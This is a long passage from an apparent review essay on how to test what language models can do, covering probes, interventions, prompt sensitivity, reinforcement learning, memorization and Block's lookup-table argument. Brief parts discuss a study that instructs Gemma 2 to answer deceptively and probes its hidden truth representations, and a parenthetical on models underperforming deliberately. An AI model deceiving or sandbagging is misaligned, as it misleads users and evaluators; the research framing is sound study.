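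Probes can also rely on accidents of the data. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of models, notes that a word's frequency correlates with its part of speech, so a probe that seems to detect nouns and verbs may be detecting common and rare words. Similarly, Villuri and colleagues found that when models wrote their own conclusions, ten features of the visible answer, such as its length and format, predicted whether it was correct at least as well as the hidden states did. This happened because these models tended to fail by writing fragments. Researchers can guard against some of this by comparing a probe with simpler predictors, but even good controls don't show that the network uses what the probe finds.

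To show that a model uses a property encoded in its hidden state, researchers change the hidden state, leave the context alone and see whether the output changes. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) removed properties such as part of speech from the hidden states of BERT, an earlier language model, and measured the effect on its word predictions. How well a probe could read a property did not correlate with how much the model's predictions depended on it.

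Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, ran a finer-grained version with Gemma 2. They told the model to answer true-or-false questions deceptively, and used a probe that predicts from the model's hidden states whether a statement is true. They broke each hidden state into features with a second network, then ranked the features once by how much weight the probe gave them and once by how sensitive the model's answer was to them. Only 12 of the top 100 features were on both lists. Removing features that were on both lists changed the model's answer for 13% to 27% of the statements, depending on how many they removed. Removing features that only the probe relied on changed about 6% of answers, and removing random features changed 1%.

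The contrast was smaller, at 12.2% and 8.5%, when the features were chosen on half of the statements and tested on the other half, so the features that only the probe relied on also had some effect. The intervention did not bring out truthful answers either. In one set of 800 statements, it changed 86 answers from True to False and only 4 from False to True, and accuracy did not improve. The features clearly affected what the model said, but this falls short of showing that the instruction was masking an ability to tell the truth.

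An intervention is most informative about an ability when we can predict a particular result from the ability. If a network answers "What is 23 + 34?" by adding, replacing its internal record of 23 with a record of 24 should change the answer to 58. That change would be more direct evidence against a stored answer than any further right answer could be. This test resembles Harding and Sharadin's test for attempts, except that the change is made inside the network instead of in the question.

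Researchers also make interventions in particular contexts. If a researcher traces how a network carries a digit in a few hundred sums, the same mechanism should work for 68 + 57. That gives the researcher a reason to expect 125 that a list of right answers doesn't provide. But another part of the network might take over for certain inputs, and the researcher can rule that out only by examining those inputs or by understanding the rest of the network.

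## Failures that do not show inability

A language model whose answer to 23 + 34 is marked wrong may be unable to add, or there may be another explanation. The developer's instructions might forbid arithmetic, or the marking program might reject a correct answer because of its form. Psychologists who study infants and animals face the same difficulty and developed much of the method for dealing with it.

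### Competence and performance

In *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965), Chomsky distinguished competence, a speaker's knowledge of her language, from performance, her use of it on particular occasions. A native English speaker may say "I swimmed yesterday" although she knows the past tense of "swim". She may also lose track of a sentence with several nested clauses because her working memory is limited, even though she knows the grammar. But if she speaks only English and can't follow a sentence of Mandarin, she fails because she doesn't know the language.

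Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, argues that researchers should apply the distinction between performance and competence to machines. One of his examples is that infants drop their toys, apparently because of poor motor control and not because they don't expect things to fall. When psychologists showed infants a puppet show, which didn't require them to hold anything, the infants stared longer at objects that floated without support than at objects resting on a surface.

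Most of Firestone's machine examples concern networks that classify images. Some of these networks confidently label patterns of visual noise as familiar objects, such as a crossword puzzle, which seems a bizarre mistake. But such a network has to choose from a fixed list of labels, so it cannot answer that the picture only looks a bit like a crossword. When Zhou and Firestone made people choose from the same labels, they agreed with the networks more often than chance. So at least part of the difference between people and networks came from the answers available to them.

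The distinction applies less obviously to language models. The linguist Roni Katzir (2023) argues that their behaviour directly reflects their competence. Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, take him to mean that a network always computes the same probabilities from the same context, so extra time would not help it recover from a mistake, though it might help a person. That is true of any one context, but a claim of ability covers many contexts, and a model can answer poorly in one and well in another that asks for the same thing. Many models can also now use extra time by generating reasoning before they answer.

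### Keeping the distinction from excusing everything

If any failure might be due to a performance constraint, a model's defenders can explain away every failure. To prevent this, they need to name the constraint, and a tester needs to remove it while keeping the task itself equally hard.

Suppose a model gets 30% of eight-digit sums right, and someone blames the tokenizer for cutting long numbers into uneven pieces. A tester can put a space between the digits in the same sums, so that each digit becomes a separate token. As a control, the tester can instead add extra spaces to the surrounding words, which changes the text but not how the numbers are tokenized. If accuracy rises to 90% only when the digits are spaced, the tokenizer was an obstacle. If accuracy stays at 30%, the tokenizer doesn't explain the failures, and someone defending the model's ability must offer another explanation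 or accept that the model probably can't do these sums.

If a tester tries enough ways to explain away a model's failure, one will eventually seem to work by chance. Suppose a model's true accuracy is 50% whatever the prompt, and a tester tries twenty prompts on 100 questions each. The best of the twenty will score about 59% on average. The tester therefore has to repeat the best prompt on new questions before concluding that it improves the model's accuracy.

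Firestone describes two failures that survived attempts to explain them away. One is chimpanzees' failure to learn language. Chimpanzees raised among people don't learn to speak, but this might only be because they have the wrong vocal tract, so researchers taught sign language to a chimpanzee called Nim Chimpsky. He learned some signs and short phrases but never acquired the grammar, which makes it more plausible that chimpanzees lack the competence for language.

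In the other case, Kim and colleagues trained nine image networks on simple drawings. The networks learned to tell whether one shape was inside another, but they stayed at or near chance when judging whether two shapes were the same. For one such problem, people need six examples, while the best network was not significantly above chance after a million. Firestone considers whether the comparison was unfair to the networks, but the networks and the people had the same two labels to choose from, the drawings did not evidently favour human eyes, and even ducklings can manage similar tasks.

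He concludes that the difference is probably deep, but limits this conclusion to the kind of network that Kim and colleagues used. That caution was wise, because Tartaglini, Feucht and colleagues (2023) later found that some networks with a different design and more extensive pretraining could learn the same-or-different relation and apply it almost perfectly to unfamiliar kinds of images. Even when every other explanation for a failure has been ruled out, the failure is evidence of inability only in the system tested, and perhaps in others very like it.

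### Asking a model and reading its probabilities

A tester can check whether a model has learned that "keys" takes a plural verb in two ways. One is to give the model the words "The keys to the cabinet" and compare the probabilities of "are" and "is" as the next word. The other is to put the same words inside a question about which word is most likely to come next. Hu and Levy call the second method metalinguistic because it asks for a judgement about language. A model that would have continued the sentence correctly could still fail to interpret the question or to answer it accurately.

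They compared the methods on six models: three sizes of Google's Flan-T5, from 80 million to 3 billion weights, and three versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. Each task had a direct version and three prompted versions. One task was to predict the last word of 384 simple factual sentences and 222 extracts from news articles. Another used 395 pairs of endings, only one of them plausible, such as an archer releasing an arrow or an interview. The remaining tasks used 735 pairs of sentences like "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied". Their prompts asked either whether a single sentence was good English or which of the two was better.

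The direct method nearly always did best, with exceptions such as the smallest Flan-T5 on word prediction. The results of the two methods also correlated less well as the task and the prompt moved further from predicting the next word. Hu and Levy conclude that failing a metalinguistic prompt is not conclusive evidence that a model lacks the relevant knowledge of language.

Hu and Levy suggest that the probabilities a model gives to sentences could count as its competence, and its responses to prompts as its performance. This distinction is slightly too simple, because their prompted scores also came from probabilities, such as those of "Yes" and "No". Both methods therefore measure the same network in different contexts. Measuring sentence probabilities directly doesn't always produce better results, either. In a preliminary test on pairs of Mandarin sentences, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.6 by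 the direct method and 0.8 with each of the prompts. Hu and Levy suspect that a model trained mostly on English benefits from seeing more Chinese before it has to score a Chinese sentence, which would mean that the lack of context lowered its direct score.

Researchers have also disagreed publicly about the choice of method. Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2023) asked three language models whether sentences were grammatical, and reported low accuracy, unstable answers and a bias towards "yes". Hu and colleagues (2024) turned the same materials into pairs of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences and compared the probabilities that models assigned to them. They found knowledge of grammar that the questions had hidden. Dentella and colleagues replied that this method held models to a different standard than people, and so overestimated the models.

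A bias towards "yes" can hide a distinction that a model does make, as it did in the small model that answered YES to all of Villuri and colleagues' logic questions. Hu and Levy's results fit this explanation. Every model that scored above chance did better when asked to choose the better of two sentences than when asked a yes-or-no question about one, and a general preference for "yes" cannot affect a choice between two sentences.

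The reply from Dentella and colleagues still has some force, because people in such experiments have to give judgements. Much of the disagreement is about whether the ability in question is judging sentences on request or having learned the difference between grammatical and ungrammatical ones. Judging on request includes interpreting the question, so comparing a model with people on that ability is unfair if only the model is spared this demand. The probabilities are better evidence of whether the model has learned the difference.

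These experiments used models that are now old, and the gap may matter less for newer ones. In the 2026 logic task, the probe's advantage over the output scores almost disappeared in the largest model. Outsiders often can't check the leading commercial models in this way. OpenAI, for example, stopped letting users obtain the probability of an arbitrary token from one of its GPT-3.5 models.

### Demands unrelated to the ability

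The prompts in these experiments added work that had little to do with grammar. Developmental psychologists call such additions task demands. The term can mislead, because Voudouris and colleagues use "demands" for what makes the task itself hard. In arithmetic, larger numbers are demands in their sense, whereas putting the same sums into stories adds a task demand, because it also requires reading.

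In *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, Hu and Frank (2024) asked whether these extra demands hurt weak models more than strong ones, as they seem to hurt younger children more than older ones. If a weak model lacked the ability, one might expect it to do equally badly however the tester asked. They tested 13 models from five families, ranging from 1 billion to 70 billion weights, none trained to follow instructions.

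In two tasks, the model was tested both by having it write its own answer and by comparing the probabilities it gave to listed answers. One task was completing patterns of digits. The other was solving puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. For example, a chair and a coat cost $13 together, and the chair costs $10 more than the coat, so how much is the coat? (It costs $1.50, not $3.) In two further tasks, predicting words and recognising grammatical sentences, the model was tested both with a metalinguistic prompt, which asks a question about the language, and by reading its probabilities directly.

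The less demanding method generally gave better results, and its advantage tended to shrink as models got larger. This narrowing was statistically significant for the digit patterns (p = 0.009), word prediction (p = 0.005) and grammaticality (p = 0.046), but not for the puzzles. In the Pythia family, the gap stayed roughly flat on several tasks. Hu and Frank also tested OLMo 7B at ten points in its training. On both tasks they tried, it performed well earlier in training with the less demanding method.

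Part of this pattern could arise without any hidden ability, because listing the answers also makes guessing easier. Hu and Frank measured most of the gaps as a difference in log odds, where the log odds of an accuracy p is ln(p / (1 − p)). Suppose a model that can't do a task at all picks from five listed answers at random and scores 20%, but writes the right answer unaided only 0.1% of the time. The gap is about 5.5, even though the model has no ability for the harder method to mask. For a strong model that scores 90% with the answers listed and 80% without, the gap is only about 0.8.

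The puzzles show how this can mislead. The smaller models gave slightly more probability to the correct answer than to the tempting one, but gave more to other, odder answers than to either. A test that compares only two answers therefore credits a model for an answer it would rarely write. The grammaticality test avoids this problem because guessing scores 50% under either method, and the word-prediction test has no list to guess from. Those two results are better evidence that extra demands hide what small models can do, although the grammaticality result was only just significant.

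### Wording, format and scoring

Some obstacles seem too trivial to count as demands. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) varied features such as separators, spacing and capital letters without changing the meaning of the prompts. The accuracy of Meta's Llama 2 with 13 billion weights differed by as much as 76 percentage points between the best and worst formats. A tester who used a bad format could have concluded that the model could not do a task that it did well in another format.

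A later paper, *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025), attributes much of this apparent sensitivity to scoring methods that reject correct answers phrased in unexpected ways, rather than to the models themselves. The researchers tested seven models, including newer ones from the GPT and Gemini families, on six benchmarks with twelve prompt templates. When another language model judged whether each answer was right, scores varied much less between templates, and the ranking of the models became more consistent.

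One of the methods they blame is comparing the probabilities of fixed answers, which Hu and Levy recommend for studying grammar. This can go wrong in a variant of the earlier medical example. Suppose a model gives "urgent review" a probability of 0.30, "immediate escalation" 0.25 and "no action" 0.45, and either of the first two is correct. A test that lists only "urgent review" and "no action" marks the model wrong, although it gives a correct answer with probability 0.55. If a new prompt moves 0.20 from "immediate escalation" to "urgent review", the test marks the model right, although the probability of a correct answer is still 0.55. The method works well for "is" and "are" because each option is a single fixed word.

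Better scoring doesn't remove every effect of wording, so testers who compare models still have to choose a prompt. HELM, a large collection of tests, uses the same prompts for all models. The HELM paper accepts that other prompts might give better results and even change the ranking, but regards prompts as part of how users behave. Harding and Sharadin object that this confuses what a model can do with what its users can do with it. They would test each model under the conditions in which it does best, provided it is still attempting the task. Their proposal makes sense for comparing abilities, but it is fair only if testers search equally hard for each model's best conditions.

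### Revealing an ability or creating one

The longer that search goes on, the more reason we have to worry that the tester is supplying the ability. If a teacher coaches a pupil until the pupil gets a sum right, this doesn't show that the pupil could do it all along. The same worry applies to each of the changes testers commonly make.

Rewording the question is usually the safest way to test whether a failure shows inability. If a model fails on "23 and 34 make what?" and succeeds on "What is 23 + 34?", the new wording did not teach it to add. It is useful to check how much information the change supplies. Sums of two-digit numbers range from 20 to 198, so an answer takes up to about 7.5 bits to specify, and a table of all 8,100 sums would take around 60,000 bits. No short rewording could contain that table. A short text can still supply a missing rule, however. If a model can already reverse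 digits but does not know an invented code for dates, "Write the day backwards" could be all it needs to use the code.

Harding and Sharadin suggest that worked examples help a model to identify the task and attempt it. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) gave the examples random labels, so that a positive film review might be labelled "negative". This barely reduced accuracy on a range of classification and multiple-choice tasks. Since many of the labels were wrong, the examples must have helped mostly by showing the format, the possible labels and the kind of text to expect.

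Even so, examples can teach a model something new. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Wei and colleagues (2023) reversed the labels consistently, so that every positive review was labelled "negative". Large models tended to pick up the reversed rule from the prompt, while small ones mostly kept to the usual meanings. A tester can therefore try examples with correct, random and reversed labels. If random labels help as much as correct ones, the examples can't have taught the model which answer goes with which question.

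A model that reasons before answering gets no new information from outside, because it generates the reasoning itself. Harding and Sharadin think that reasoning makes an attempt more likely to succeed, without affecting whether the model attempts the task. The extra text also allows more computation, since the network runs once for every token. This computation sometimes seems to help even when the text has no content, as when Gekhman and colleagues replaced a model's reasoning with "Let me think." repeated many times.

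A model that adds eight-digit numbers only when it can write down each carry is like a person who needs pencil and paper. We can say that it is able to add them if it has room to write, but not if it must answer at once. Asking whether the room to write *really* revealed the ability adds little to this description. However, the tester must not write the first few steps for the model, because then the success is partly the tester's work.

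Failures that disappear after further training are the hardest to interpret. In one of Firestone's examples, networks classified a picture of a cat with elephant skin as an elephant because they relied on texture rather than shape. Geirhos and colleagues trained networks on images whose texture did not indicate what they showed, and these networks classified such pictures as cats. Firestone concludes that the earlier networks could have used shape but that their task didn't require it. The experiment doesn't establish this, because we would see the same result if the new training had taught the networks to use shape.

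Harding and Sharadin's answer is to look at the cost. If a little training, compared with what the model has already had, is enough to make it succeed, they count this as indirect evidence that the ability was there before. They also suggest measuring how hard an ability is to bring out by the computing power this takes. They give similar reasons for thinking that training a model to refuse harmful requests mostly changes what it attempts. Such training changes the model relatively little, its usual methods penalise large departures from the original model's responses, and a little more training easily undoes it. (A model might also underperform deliberately, and further training is one way to look for that.)

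The amount of training a model needs before it succeeds is an imperfect guide to whether it already had the ability, since some things can be learned with little training, as a newly invented date code might be. Training on *unrelated* material is more informative. Suppose a model fails at sums, and a tester trains it to answer questions about capital cities in a fixed format. If it then gets the sums right too, the training can't have taught it to add, and the format was probably the obstacle.

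Another check is to make the same change to a model known to lack the ability. If that model improves as much, the change itself probably supplied what was missing. If it doesn't improve, the two models must have differed beforehand, but not necessarily in that ability. A ten-year-old may learn some algebra from a lesson that teaches a toddler nothing, because she has more of the skills the lesson requires, even if she knew no algebra before. The ideal control would match the tested model in everything except the ability, but building one for a large language model is expensive.

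### Does reinforcement learning teach anything new?

These questions matter most for reinforcement learning, which developers now use to improve models at mathematics and programming. The model generates several responses to a problem, a program marks each one right or wrong, and training adjusts the weights to make the correct responses more likely. The question is whether this gives the model new abilities or makes it use existing ones more reliably.

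Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and questions about images. They used pass@k, the probability that at least one of k responses is correct. The trained models scored higher when k was 1, but the original models improved faster as k grew and overtook them when k reached the tens or hundreds.

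The curves can cross, as in this invented example. On a test of 100 problems, the original model solves each of 90 problems with probability 0.05 per response and never solves the other 10. The trained model solves each of 70 problems with probability 0.80 per response and never solves the other 30.

| | pass@1 | pass@10 | pass@30 | pass@100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original model | 0.045 | 0.361 | 0.707 | 0.895 |
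| Trained model | 0.560 | 0.700 | 0.700 | 0.700 |

The training has made success far more likely on most of the problems but has eliminated it on 20 that the original model occasionally solved. Yue and colleagues interpret their curves in much this way. They also found that the original models were already reasonably likely to generate the kind of reasoning the trained models used. Training a model on a stronger model's written reasoning, by contrast, did extend the range of problems it could solve.

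These results don't show that the original model was already able, in the ordinary sense, to solve the problems. A model that succeeds one time in twenty is not reliable, so if ability requires reliable success, the training created it. Even so, the right answer may be the original model's most frequent one if its wrong answers are scattered widely enough. A tester can then find it by drawing many responses and choosing the most common answer, without a program to check them.

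A correct answer may also be a lucky guess. The answers in AIME, an American mathematics competition that researchers often use as a test, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that picked one at random each time would have a 64% chance of getting a given problem right at least once in 1,024 tries. Yue and colleagues inspected some of the original models' responses to hard problems and usually found at least one with valid reasoning. The results on the programming tests, where guessing is very unlikely to succeed, also support their conclusion.

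Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, thought this problem was more serious. They counted a response as correct only if both its reasoning and its answer were right, and used another language model to check the reasoning. By this stricter measure, the trained model stayed ahead on AIME problems at every k they tried. The result depends on how well the checker judges proofs, but it suggests that some of the original models' successes after many attempts were right answers reached by bad reasoning.

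Others questioned whether the training had gone on long enough. For *ProRL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 1.5 billion weights for more than 2,000 steps on a wide mix of problems. The trained model solved some kinds of problem that the starting model had failed to solve no matter how many responses they drew. The gains were largest where the starting model had been weakest. On some mathematics tests where the starting model had already done well, training narrowed the range of problems the model could solve, as Yue and colleagues would predict.

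*Spurious Rewards*, by Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), supports the view that training sometimes only brings out what a model can already do. They trained a mathematical model from Alibaba's Qwen family with rewards assigned at random. Its accuracy on a standard set of problems rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points when the rewards were accurate. Random rewards contain no information about which responses are right, so most of the improvement must have come from habits the model already had. The same treatment often did nothing for models from other families, so a researcher who had tested only Qwen might have concluded too broadly that reinforcement learning never teaches anything.

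There is no general reason why reinforcement learning couldn't teach a model to do something it was previously unable to do. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, started with random weights and learned to play chess at a superhuman level by reinforcement learning alone. Some sequence of random moves would have beaten a grandmaster, but nobody thinks AlphaZero could play before training. Language models usually start from a much better position, but the training still needs some successes to reinforce. If a model solves a problem once in 1,000 responses, a batch of 16 will contain a success only about 1.6% of the time. Easier problems can help, because learning to solve them may make success on harder ones more likely.

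Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) tested this idea in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, using small models and artificial problems so that they knew exactly what each model had seen in pretraining. Reinforcement learning extended what the models could solve, even with 128 responses allowed per problem, if pretraining had left room for improvement and the training problems were difficult for the model but within its reach. When the problems were too easy or too hard, reinforcement learning added little or nothing.

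Reinforcement learning can make existing successes more frequent or add new ones, depending on what the model could do beforehand and which problems it practises on. This explains most of the conflicting results. The crossing of the curves is good evidence that a particular round of training mainly made existing successes more frequent, provided that the successes at large k are not guesses. It doesn't show that the next round will do the same. For most commercial models, outsiders can't make the comparison because they have neither the pretraining text nor the weights from before the reinforcement learning.

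## Correct answers that do not show ability

A right answer can mislead a tester as easily as a wrong one. Suppose a model is asked whether 91 is prime and correctly answers no. It may have factored 91 into 7 × 13, guessed, repeated an answer from its training text, or simply answered no as it does for every number above 50. The answer is the same in each case, but how well the model will do on other numbers depends on how it reached that answer.

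Asking more questions can tell these cases apart. The table shows how often a model would be right about numbers from 51 to 100 if it used only one method. The table assumes that the memorising model guesses whenever it has no stored answer.

| How the model answers | Same question, after a right answer | A new number at random | A new number that is prime |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Guesses yes or no | 50% | 50% | 50% |
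| Repeats a memorised answer | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| Always says no | 100% | 80% | 0% |
| Looks for factors correctly | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A tester can detect luck by repeating the questions and memory by asking new ones. Neither check detects the shortcut, because only ten of these fifty numbers are prime. To detect it, the tester has to ask about the primes in particular, which means suspecting the shortcut first. Real models also mix methods, so a score of 85% could come from memory on some questions and calculation on others.

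### Word overlap in tests of inference

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, found a shortcut of this kind in networks that judge whether one sentence follows from another. For example, "The doctor paid the actor" follows from "The doctor paid the actor and left". In a standard collection of such pairs, the second sentence followed from the first about nine times in ten when the first contained all its words. A network could therefore do well on those pairs by checking for shared words.

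To find out whether networks did this, McCoy and colleagues wrote new pairs with the same overlap, but the second sentence followed from the first in only half of them. "The doctor was paid by the actor", for instance, does not imply "The doctor paid the actor". They tested four networks trained on the standard collection, including BERT, which scored 84% on the standard test. On the new pairs, the networks were nearly always right when the second sentence followed. When it didn't, they mostly scored far below the 50% that guessing would give.

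A score well below chance is more informative here than a score near chance. A network that merely couldn't handle the new sentences should have made mistakes in both directions, but these networks kept classifying the second sentence as following from the first. Adding similar pairs to the training data greatly improved the results, which suggests that the original data had done little to train the networks beyond the shortcut. The experiment is evidence about how a good score can arise, but not about what current language models do, since these networks are much smaller and older.

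### A dataset that a model could recite

It is easier to suspect memorization than a shortcut, because a tester can ask a model to recite the test. In *Causal Reasoning and Large Language Models*, Kıcıman, Ness and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-4 on the Tübingen cause-effect pairs, a public dataset of paired variables that researchers had used for years. For altitude and temperature, for example, the right answer is that altitude affects temperature. GPT-4 got 97% of the pairs right, 13 percentage points more than the best earlier method.

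They then gave GPT-4 part of a row from the dataset and asked it to fill in the rest. It reproduced 61% of the missing entries and completed a quarter of the rows without a mistake. GPT-4 had evidently been trained on the dataset and memorised some of it.

The recitation test does not show that GPT-4 got its 97% by reciting. A model could learn from ordinary text that mountains are cold and answer the question without having seen the dataset. The test does show that the score alone is not enough to tell which explanation is right. GPT-4 also worked from the names of the variables, whereas the earlier methods inferred the direction of cause from numbers, such as temperatures recorded at many altitudes. Even if GPT-4 had memorised none of the dataset, its answers would be evidence that it knows familiar causal facts, not that it can discover unfamiliar ones from data.

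### New and altered questions

When a test is already public, a tester can alter its questions and see whether the score falls. For *Putnam-AXIOM* (2025), Gulati, Miranda and colleagues took problems from the Putnam, an American university mathematics competition, and changed the constants and variable names in 100 of them. OpenAI's o1-preview, the strongest model tested, solved 41.9% of the original problems and scored 19.6 percentage points lower on the altered ones. The other eighteen models also did worse. Memory of the originals is a likely cause, because the altered problems call for the same reasoning, though new constants can also make the arithmetic messier.

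Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025) made a more drastic change in *MATH-Perturb*. They rewrote 279 hard competition problems so that each looked much the same but the original method no longer worked. To take a simple example that is not from the paper, a standard inequality shows that the smallest value of x + 1/x is 2 when x can be any positive number. If x must be at least 2, the smallest value is 2.5, but a model that applies the inequality out of habit will still answer 2. On the rewritten problems, the accuracy of OpenAI's o1-mini fell by 16.5 percentage points and that of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking by 12.9. The researchers found models using a familiar method without checking that it still applied, which is closer to a shortcut than to recitation. But the rewritten problems were often harder too, so the drop overstates how much the original scores depended on this habit.

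When Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) wrote new school arithmetic problems to match a well-known public set, some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems, but the leading models scored about the same on both sets. Stronger models have since replaced all the models in these studies, so the size of these drops is a poor guide to how much current models' scores would fall.

Replacing a test's items with new ones also detects memorization better than it detects shortcuts. If someone had collected new sentence pairs in the same way as the standard collection, word overlap would probably have predicted the answers for those too. The networks would have kept their high scores, and the tester would have wrongly concluded that they could judge inferences in general.

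### When a shortcut counts as the ability

Some shortcuts always give the right answer. A whole number is divisible by 3 exactly when the sum of its digits is, so a pupil who adds the digits can tell which numbers are divisible by 3. It would be odd to say she can't just because she hasn't done the division. Harding and Sharadin take the same view of Kevin using a rule of thumb that is right about every vase.

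"Every vase" has to include more than the vases that exist today. If all current forgeries are shabby, judging by condition works only until somebody makes a clean one. The digit rule doesn't have this weakness, because arithmetic guarantees it for every number. So a shortcut should count as the ability if it works in every case the claim covers, including cases that could easily arise but haven't yet.

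How wide that range is depends on the claim. Suppose a model labels a film review positive whenever the reviewer calls the film funny. This might work well for romantic comedies and badly for horror films. Harding and Sharadin say that a test should have ecological validity, meaning that it should resemble the conditions in which people will use the model. If people will use the model almost entirely on reviews of romantic comedies, the test should contain a high proportion of those. A good score then supports the claim that the model can sort reviews of romantic comedies, but gives little support to the claim that it can sort film reviews in general.

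Other claims are about the method used to reach the answers. A pupil who knows only the digit rule can't do long division, however many right answers she gives. Claims that a system reasons, understands or is intelligent may also be about method, and the best-known argument for this view describes a machine that never gives a wrong response.

### Block's lookup machine

Block asks us to imagine every conversation that two people could type in an hour. The number is enormous but finite, because people can type only so much in that time. A large team of programmers picks out the conversations in which the second party's replies are all sensible. To keep the replies consistent, they might base them all on what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. They then store the chosen conversations in a machine.

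When a judge types a remark, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one, and prints the next line. The judge replies, and the machine finds the conversations that begin with all three lines. A tidier version stores a tree that branches for each remark the judge might make during the hour and holds one sensible reply to each.

The machine has a general capacity to respond sensibly to any remarks for at least an hour, yet Block thinks it "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it prints a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun before the test began, as a reply to that exact conversation. Block concludes that a general capacity for sensible replies is not enough for intelligence, and that how a system produces them also matters.

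He supports this with a chess player called Jones, who plays two grandmasters at once. Jones has White against one and Black against the other, and he copies each grandmaster's moves into the other game. His play is brilliant, but it is no evidence of his intelligence once we know how he does it. Block's machine echoes its programmers in a similar way. (It differs from a two-way radio, which also passes on somebody else's words, because the programmers never hear the judge's questions. The machine can respond without them.)

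Block claims only that at least one way of producing sensible replies, looking them all up, is not intelligent. His argument allows for intelligent systems that work differently from people. He imagines Martians who write for our journals and make films we enjoy, but whose minds process information quite differently from ours, and he thinks it would be chauvinist to call them unintelligent.

Block considers the objection that the machine would be too large to exist. He supposes that there are 10^15 meaningful sentences of twenty words and that an hour's conversation contains a hundred sentences, which gives 10^1500 possible conversations, far more than the number of particles in the universe. He replies that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he is attacking a claim about what intelligence *is*, and even an imaginary exception would show that the claim isn't true by definition.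 He adds that the laws of nature might permit such a machine.

### Whether it can respond, and whether it does so intelligently

People often cite Block's machine as though it showed that sensible replies are no evidence of an ability to reply sensibly. It shows nothing of the kind. The machine can respond sensibly to anything a judge types in an hour, because Block built that into the example. What he denies is that it does so intelligently. (By "intelligent" he means having thought or reason at all, not being cleverer than somebody else.)

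For many purposes, only the first question matters. A firm that wants its customers' letters answered needs sensible answers to the letters it will receive, and a table containing those answers would be enough. The second question matters more when someone wants to rely on the system outside the established range. Block's machine has no replies stored for anything after the first hour, and the judge could not tell this from its performance during that hour. In response to a related complaint, Block points out that people have limits too, since nobody could pass a test lasting five hundred years. That is a fair defence of his argument, but a person's conversation doesn't usually end abruptly at a time someone else chose.

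Some philosophers reject Block's answer to the second question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* suggests that such a machine still processes information, though perhaps inefficiently, which might justify crediting it with some intelligence. McDermott's *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test* (2013) gives a more detailed argument.

He first insists that the table be complete. It is tempting to imagine a modest table plus a few programming tricks, but he thinks that anyone who got such a program through the test would have had to solve hard problems in artificial intelligence along the way. Even with strict limits on what the judge may type, he estimates about 10^367 possible remarks at each turn. Fifty exchanges then give about 10^18,350 conversations. (McDermott prints 10^17,500, which seems to be a slip, but the argument doesn't depend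 on it.)

He then asks where the table might come from. Suppose that cognitive science one day produces a program that models Aunt Bertha well enough to talk as she does, and that we are willing to credit this program with beliefs and intelligence. The program repeats a cycle in which it reads a remark, updates its stored beliefs and replies. McDermott turns it into a table as follows:

1. Since the conversation lasts at most an hour, replace the repeated cycle with a separate copy of the instructions for each turn.
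2. At each turn, give every possible remark its own branch.
3. Within a branch, the remark is already known, so work out the reply in advance and store it as fixed text.
4. Delete the stored beliefs, which no longer affect anything.

The result is Block's table. Each step is a mechanical change that leaves the program's replies unchanged. Programs called compilers make similar changes, on a much smaller scale, to speed up ordinary software. McDermott sees no plausible point at which an intelligent program would become unintelligent, so he concludes that we cannot simply dismiss the possibility that the table is intelligent.

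The third step seems to deserve more suspicion than McDermott gives it. Working out the reply in every branch requires running the Aunt Bertha program on every possible remark, so all the thinking takes place before the conversation starts. McDermott rules out a table filled in by actors because it would merely transmit their thoughts after a delay. A table filled in by an intelligent program would seem to transmit the program's thoughts in much the same way. The lack of a sharp point at which intelligence disappears doesn't settle the question either. Removing grains one at a time will eventually get rid of a heap of sand, although no single grain makes the difference. The argument does make Block's verdict less obvious than the comparison with a toaster suggests, and McDermott claims little more than that.

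### Conversation as an interactive proof

Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, agrees with Block that the table is logically possible but not intelligent, and that passing a conversational test therefore doesn't logically guarantee intelligence. But he thinks a judge can still rule out the table by talking to the machine, if the judge accepts an extremely small chance of error and some weak assumptions about physics.

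His model is the interactive proof, a method from computer science in which a prover convinces a verifier of a claim by answering unpredictable questions. In his example, the prover claims that two large diagrams of dots joined by lines have different structures, meaning that no rearrangement of the dots would turn one into the other. The diagrams have thousands of dots, so the verifier would take too long to compare them directly. Instead, she secretly tosses a coin to choose one of the diagrams, scrambles its dots, shows the prover the result and asks which diagram it came from.

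If the structures really differ, a prover with enough computing power can always tell which one was scrambled. If they are the same, the scrambled copy could have come from either, and he can only guess. He has a one in two chance of being right in a single round, but only a one in 2^k chance of being right in all of k rounds, which is about one in a million for twenty rounds. The verifier gets overwhelming statistical evidence rather than an ordinary proof, and that evidence depends on the coin toss being random and staying secret.

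Shieber claims only that a conversation supports reasoning similar to that behind such a proof, not that it is one. A judge wants to establish that the machine has a *general* capacity to reply sensibly and that it doesn't look its replies up in a table.

For the first, he compares testing to throwing darts at random at a board that is partly red. If 75 of 100 darts land on red, it is very unlikely that less than half the board is red. Likewise, suppose we say that a machine has the general capacity if it would respond sensibly in more than half of all possible conversations. The judge picks k conversations at random and passes the machine if it responds sensibly in more than three-quarters of them. A machine without the capacity will pass with a probability below

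e^(−k/16)

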